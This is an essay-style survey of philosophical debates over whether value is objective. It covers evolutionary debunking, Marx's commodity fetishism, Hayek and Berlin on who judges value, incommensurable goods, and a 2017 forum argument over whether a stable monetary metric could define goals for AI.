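Cowie and Rowland recount that philosophers in the 1980s and 1990s often compared value to colour. A rose is red partly because of how human eyes respond to light, but it does not turn blue when somebody thinks it is blue. Value might similarly depend on human responses without depending on any one person's opinion. Critics answered that the comparison is poor because a rose's redness does not give anyone a reason to do anything. Others have compared value to mathematics. Numbers have no location and cause nothing, yet people know that seven is a prime number, so perhaps they can know about values in a similar way. However, scientists seem to need numbers,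 but not moral facts, to explain what they observe.

Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, compares morality with standards of evidence. The argument has three steps.

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what people have reason to believe.
2. There are facts about what people have reason to believe.
3. Therefore, there are moral facts.

Suppose trials show that penicillin cures pneumonia and that a charm does not. A villager who knows the results has a reason to believe them, even if he dislikes doctors and would rather trust the charm. As moral reasons are supposed to, this reason seems to apply to him whatever he wants, and no instrument can detect either kind. If Mackie's argument rules out moral reasons, it appears to rule out this one too. But then nobody has a reason to believe anything on the evidence, including that there are no objective values.

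In *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009), the philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that moral reasons differ from reasons for belief. Someone who knows that an act will cause pain can still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. Heathwood thinks no similar question remains about what it is reasonable to believe once the relevant descriptive facts are known. For example, if a sailor knows that all the available evidence makes a storm very likely, it is hard to see how she could still wonder whether it is reasonable to expect one. If Heathwood is right, reasons for belief may just be facts about evidence and probability, and Mackie could accept them while rejecting moral reasons.

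The comparison can also backfire. Cowie and Rowland acknowledge that someone convinced by Mackie may conclude that there are no reasons for belief either, as a few philosophers have. They add that even a successful comparison would show only that Mackie's argument contains a mistake, without showing where. At most, it would show that a value with authority over everyone is not too strange to exist, which would not help us work out what a filter or a banknote is worth.

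### Evolution and the boat to Bermuda

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, bases an objection to objective value on biology. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to do what helps them survive, and most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Animals inclined to walk off cliffs or attack their young would have left few descendants. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not have held it against them. She grants that culture and reflection also shape what people value, and that her account of evolution is partly speculative.

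Street asks how this evolutionary history relates to the truth about value, if that truth is independent of everyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, natural selection pushed people's values around as wind and tide push a boat whose owner hopes to reach Bermuda. It would take luck for the boat to get there or for our values to match the truth, so most of our judgements about value would probably be wrong.

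Street rejects the alternative, that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable, as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast. She thinks this is a poor scientific explanation because a simpler one is available. Hands jerk back from hot surfaces because animals with that reflex did better, and the reflex does not depend on perceiving any truth about value. Parents who felt they should feed a crying baby would likewise have raised more children, whether or not it was independently true that they should. Their success explains why the feeling is so common, and adding an independent truth explains nothing more.

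People can reflect on their inherited tendencies and reject some of them, but Street argues that this doesn't give them an independent guide to objective value, because they can criticise one value only by relying on others that evolution also shaped. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also argues that moral reflection is not autonomous.

Defenders of objective value can again use the comparison with evidence. Harvard's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, which is that if her argument defeats reasons for action that are independent of people's attitudes, it also defeats such reasons for belief, which are much harder to give up. Street later accepted this consequence and argued that reasons for belief also depend on people's attitudes.

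The dilemma barely weakens claims about what a creature needs. Disgust at rotten meat protected human ancestors because the meat could make them ill. Selection did track a fact about what was bad for them, and that fact can be explained in terms of microbes and stomachs alone. People can also discover that an inherited tendency is misleading them. A taste for sugar was useful when ripe fruit was scarce, but it now leads people to eat sugar that rots their teeth, and a dentist can establish this without relying on the taste. Street's argument still applies to the further claim that everybody has a reason to protect their health, whatever they want, because selection would have made people believe this whether or not it was true.

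Street thinks that things do have value, but that their value depends on our attitudes. If so, we have no reason to fear that evolution led us away from the truth about value, because there is no such truth independent of our attitudes.

### The price of a sack of coffee

In the first chapter of *Capital*, Karl Marx argued that the value of commodities is a relation between people, which they mistake for a natural property of the commodities. He called this mistake the fetishism of commodities and compared it to religion, in which he thought people imagine beings and then treat them as having lives of their own.

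A coffee grower has never met the people who make her boots or the people who drink her coffee. They all work separately and produce things to sell. Marx pointed out that a medieval serf knew he spent some of his days working for his lord. The coffee grower and the bootmakers also work for one another, but this is hard to see because they deal with one another only by buying and selling. Instead, the grower sees that a sack of coffee sells for $200 and a pair of boots costs $100, so one sack is worth two pairs.

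The next year, growers on another continent bring in a huge harvest, and the price of a sack of coffee halves to $100. The first grower's beans are as good as before and she has worked just as hard, but each pair of boots now costs her twice as much coffee. Thousands of strangers have changed what they are doing, but what she sees is a change in the value of coffee. Nobody chose the new price and she cannot argue with it, so it seems as natural as the weather. It is then easy to think that coffee has a value in the same way that it has a weight. Marx objected that no chemist had ever found exchange value in a pearl or a diamond.

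Marx did not expect people to escape this illusion just by understanding it. He wrote that the atmosphere stayed the same after scientists discovered that air is a mixture of gases. Similarly, a grower who has read *Capital* must still sell her coffee at the market price.

Marx's objection works well against the argument that gold must have a natural worth because it has fetched high prices for thousands of years. The philosopher Sally Haslanger gives a more everyday example in *Ontology and Social Construction* (1995). People who call someone "cool" may think they are describing what that person is like in themselves, but the word marks who belongs to their group. Like Marx, Haslanger argues that people have mistaken a social relation for an intrinsic property. She also insists that social relations are real. Someone whose classmates consider them uncool may have nobody to sit with at lunch,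 just as a fall in the price of coffee can leave a grower unable to afford boots.

Showing that one value is falsely claimed to be natural does not disprove other such claims. Caffeine keeps a lorry driver awake whatever other people do, even though the price of coffee depends on them. Critics therefore have to examine each claim separately, and some will withstand scrutiny. Marx also relied on facts that did not depend on custom. *Capital* contains many reports by doctors and factory inspectors on what long hours did to workers' health, which would have been weak support for his argument if harm to the lungs were only a matter of convention.

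### Who decides what is really valuable?

Someone might believe that some things really are better for people than others and still not want anyone to be in charge of saying which. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a practical reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). In his example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of it has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. The price goes up and people use less. A food company might switch to glass jars, while an electronics firm that has no good substitute for tin solder pays the higher price. Neither firm has to know why tin is scarce, and nobody else has to know how easily each firm can do without it.

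An official who wanted to set the true value of tin would need this information from every workshop in the country. Much of it changes daily, and some of it is known only to people on the spot. This is a strong argument against plans like that of the Technocrats, who wanted engineers to direct production and replace money prices with energy accounting. It is a weaker argument against objective value, because much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind concerns plain facts, such as whether a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. He claims that no one can collect all these facts in one place.

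Prices also leave out some of what matters. A man dying of pneumonia with no money doesn't raise the price of penicillin, though he needs it as much as a rich patient does.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, was more worried about tyranny. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he described how a claim to know people's true interests can become an excuse for force. The reasoning can start with an ordinary case. When a smoker craves a cigarette but wants to give up, it seems natural to say that the smoker's "real" self is the one that wants to stop. A government or a church may then claim to know what people's real selves want better than they do. Finally, it forces them to obey and denies that this is coercion, on the grounds that it is only making them do what they "really" want. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to pretending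 that it isn't coercion.

Peter Railton's theory could be abused in this way, because it says that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. An official could claim to speak for the informed version. But knowing what is good for someone does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. Even if a doctor is certain that penicillin would save a patient, in most countries the patient may refuse it if they are a competent adult. Berlin himself believed in objective values. He thought there were many of them, and that they could conflict in ways no expert could permanently resolve.

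### A tonic made with radium

Rejecting every standard except current opinion also creates a problem when buyers and sellers are both mistaken. In the 1920s, Americans could buy Radithor, a tonic of radium dissolved in water. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist, believed that it gave him energy and drank it for years. He died of radium poisoning in 1932. While he still felt well, both he and the seller thought the tonic was worth its price. To say that it was already harming him, we need a standard that does not come from what buyers and sellers believed at the time.

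Other criticisms also need a standard beyond current opinion, but that standard can still depend on people's wants or institutions. Someone who calls a share price a bubble is comparing it with the money the share is likely to pay out. The students who would have paid for everyone on their campus to leave TikTok were judging it by their own preferences, even though they kept using it. Someone who says coffee growers earn too little must be comparing their earnings with something other than the market price.

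Hayek and Berlin give good reasons to ask who will apply a standard of objective value and what powers they will have. But Berlin's warning also relies on such a standard, since people can be wrong to approve of a government that bullies them.

### Goods that share no single scale

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that value can't all be measured on one scale, because people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use hammers. Assigning something a higher number doesn't help if it is being valued in the wrong way. A man who offers a friend $500 to come to his birthday party is treating the friendship as a service, and offering $5,000 would only make this worse.

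Anderson also criticises economists for estimating the value of a life from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. A miner may take such a job because his children depend on his wages and he feels he has no choice. His pay is then poor evidence of how much he values his own life.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz suggested a test for whether two options can be ranked at all. Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and does not think either career would be better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But an extra $100 a year for lawyers would probably not settle the matter for her, so it seems that neither career is better and that they are not equal either. Someone who believes all value can be measured on a single scale can reply that one career is better and she just does not know which. That may be true of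 some choices, but people can remain undecided even when they know a great deal about both options.

A common measure is still useful for comparing goods of the same kind. Suppose a council spends $5 million to make a dangerous bend safer, which will save one life, and rejects five improvements to pedestrian crossings that would each save one life for $1 million. It could have saved five lives for the same money, and making this comparison doesn't require deciding what a life is worth in dollars. Choosing between the crossings and a new library is harder. The council can have good or bad reasons for its choice without believing that a library is worth a certain number of lives. Anderson's argument therefore counts against a single measure of all value, but leaves open whether particular judgements about value can be objectively right.

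### An argument about a metric in 2017

Several of these disagreements came up in 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A newcomer asked readers to assume that an objective and extremely stable metric of value existed, and suggested that it would make most of the forum's hard problems easy, including how to give AI systems goals that people would approve of. In later comments, the newcomer credited John Nash with finding such a metric in Ideal Money, his proposal for a currency of stable value, and argued that people's values converge on money because it is the one thing they all agree on.

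Another writer replied that the newcomer had not supplied a metric. The newcomer kept switching between claiming to have an easy solution and claiming that the problem would be easy if another one were solved, which is a much weaker claim. The writer also found nothing in Nash's lecture to suggest his currency could measure everything people value. The currency might not even keep a stable value in the future the forum was discussing, since a very advanced AI might find a cheap way to make the commodities backing it.

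The same writer pointed out that many of the things people value have no market. A husband may care a great deal about his wife's love, for example, but it is hard to see how anyone could create a market for it, and trading in that market would damage the love being priced. A third participant listed further requirements for a metric that could guide an AI, including that a computer could calculate it and that it would work in situations unlike any in the past.

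The newcomer was right that assuming an answer to one part of a problem can be a good way to make progress on the rest. The other writer accepted this, and agreed that a precise measure of what people care about would make many of the forum's problems much easier. The newcomer also had a point about money. People who disagree about religion, politics and art will usually accept the same currency, and a more stable currency would help them save, lend and plan.

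People can agree to use money without agreeing about what things are worth. Suppose a hiker would pay up to $50 for a water filter, its owner would sell it for anything above $20, and they settle on $35. Both accept dollars and agree on the price, but they trade only because the filter is worth more to the hiker than to the owner, which lets both gain from the sale.

The other writer objected that nobody could use an objective metric of value, or check whether it matched what people care about, until someone explained what the metric was. This did not prove that such a metric is impossible, and the writer did not claim that it did.
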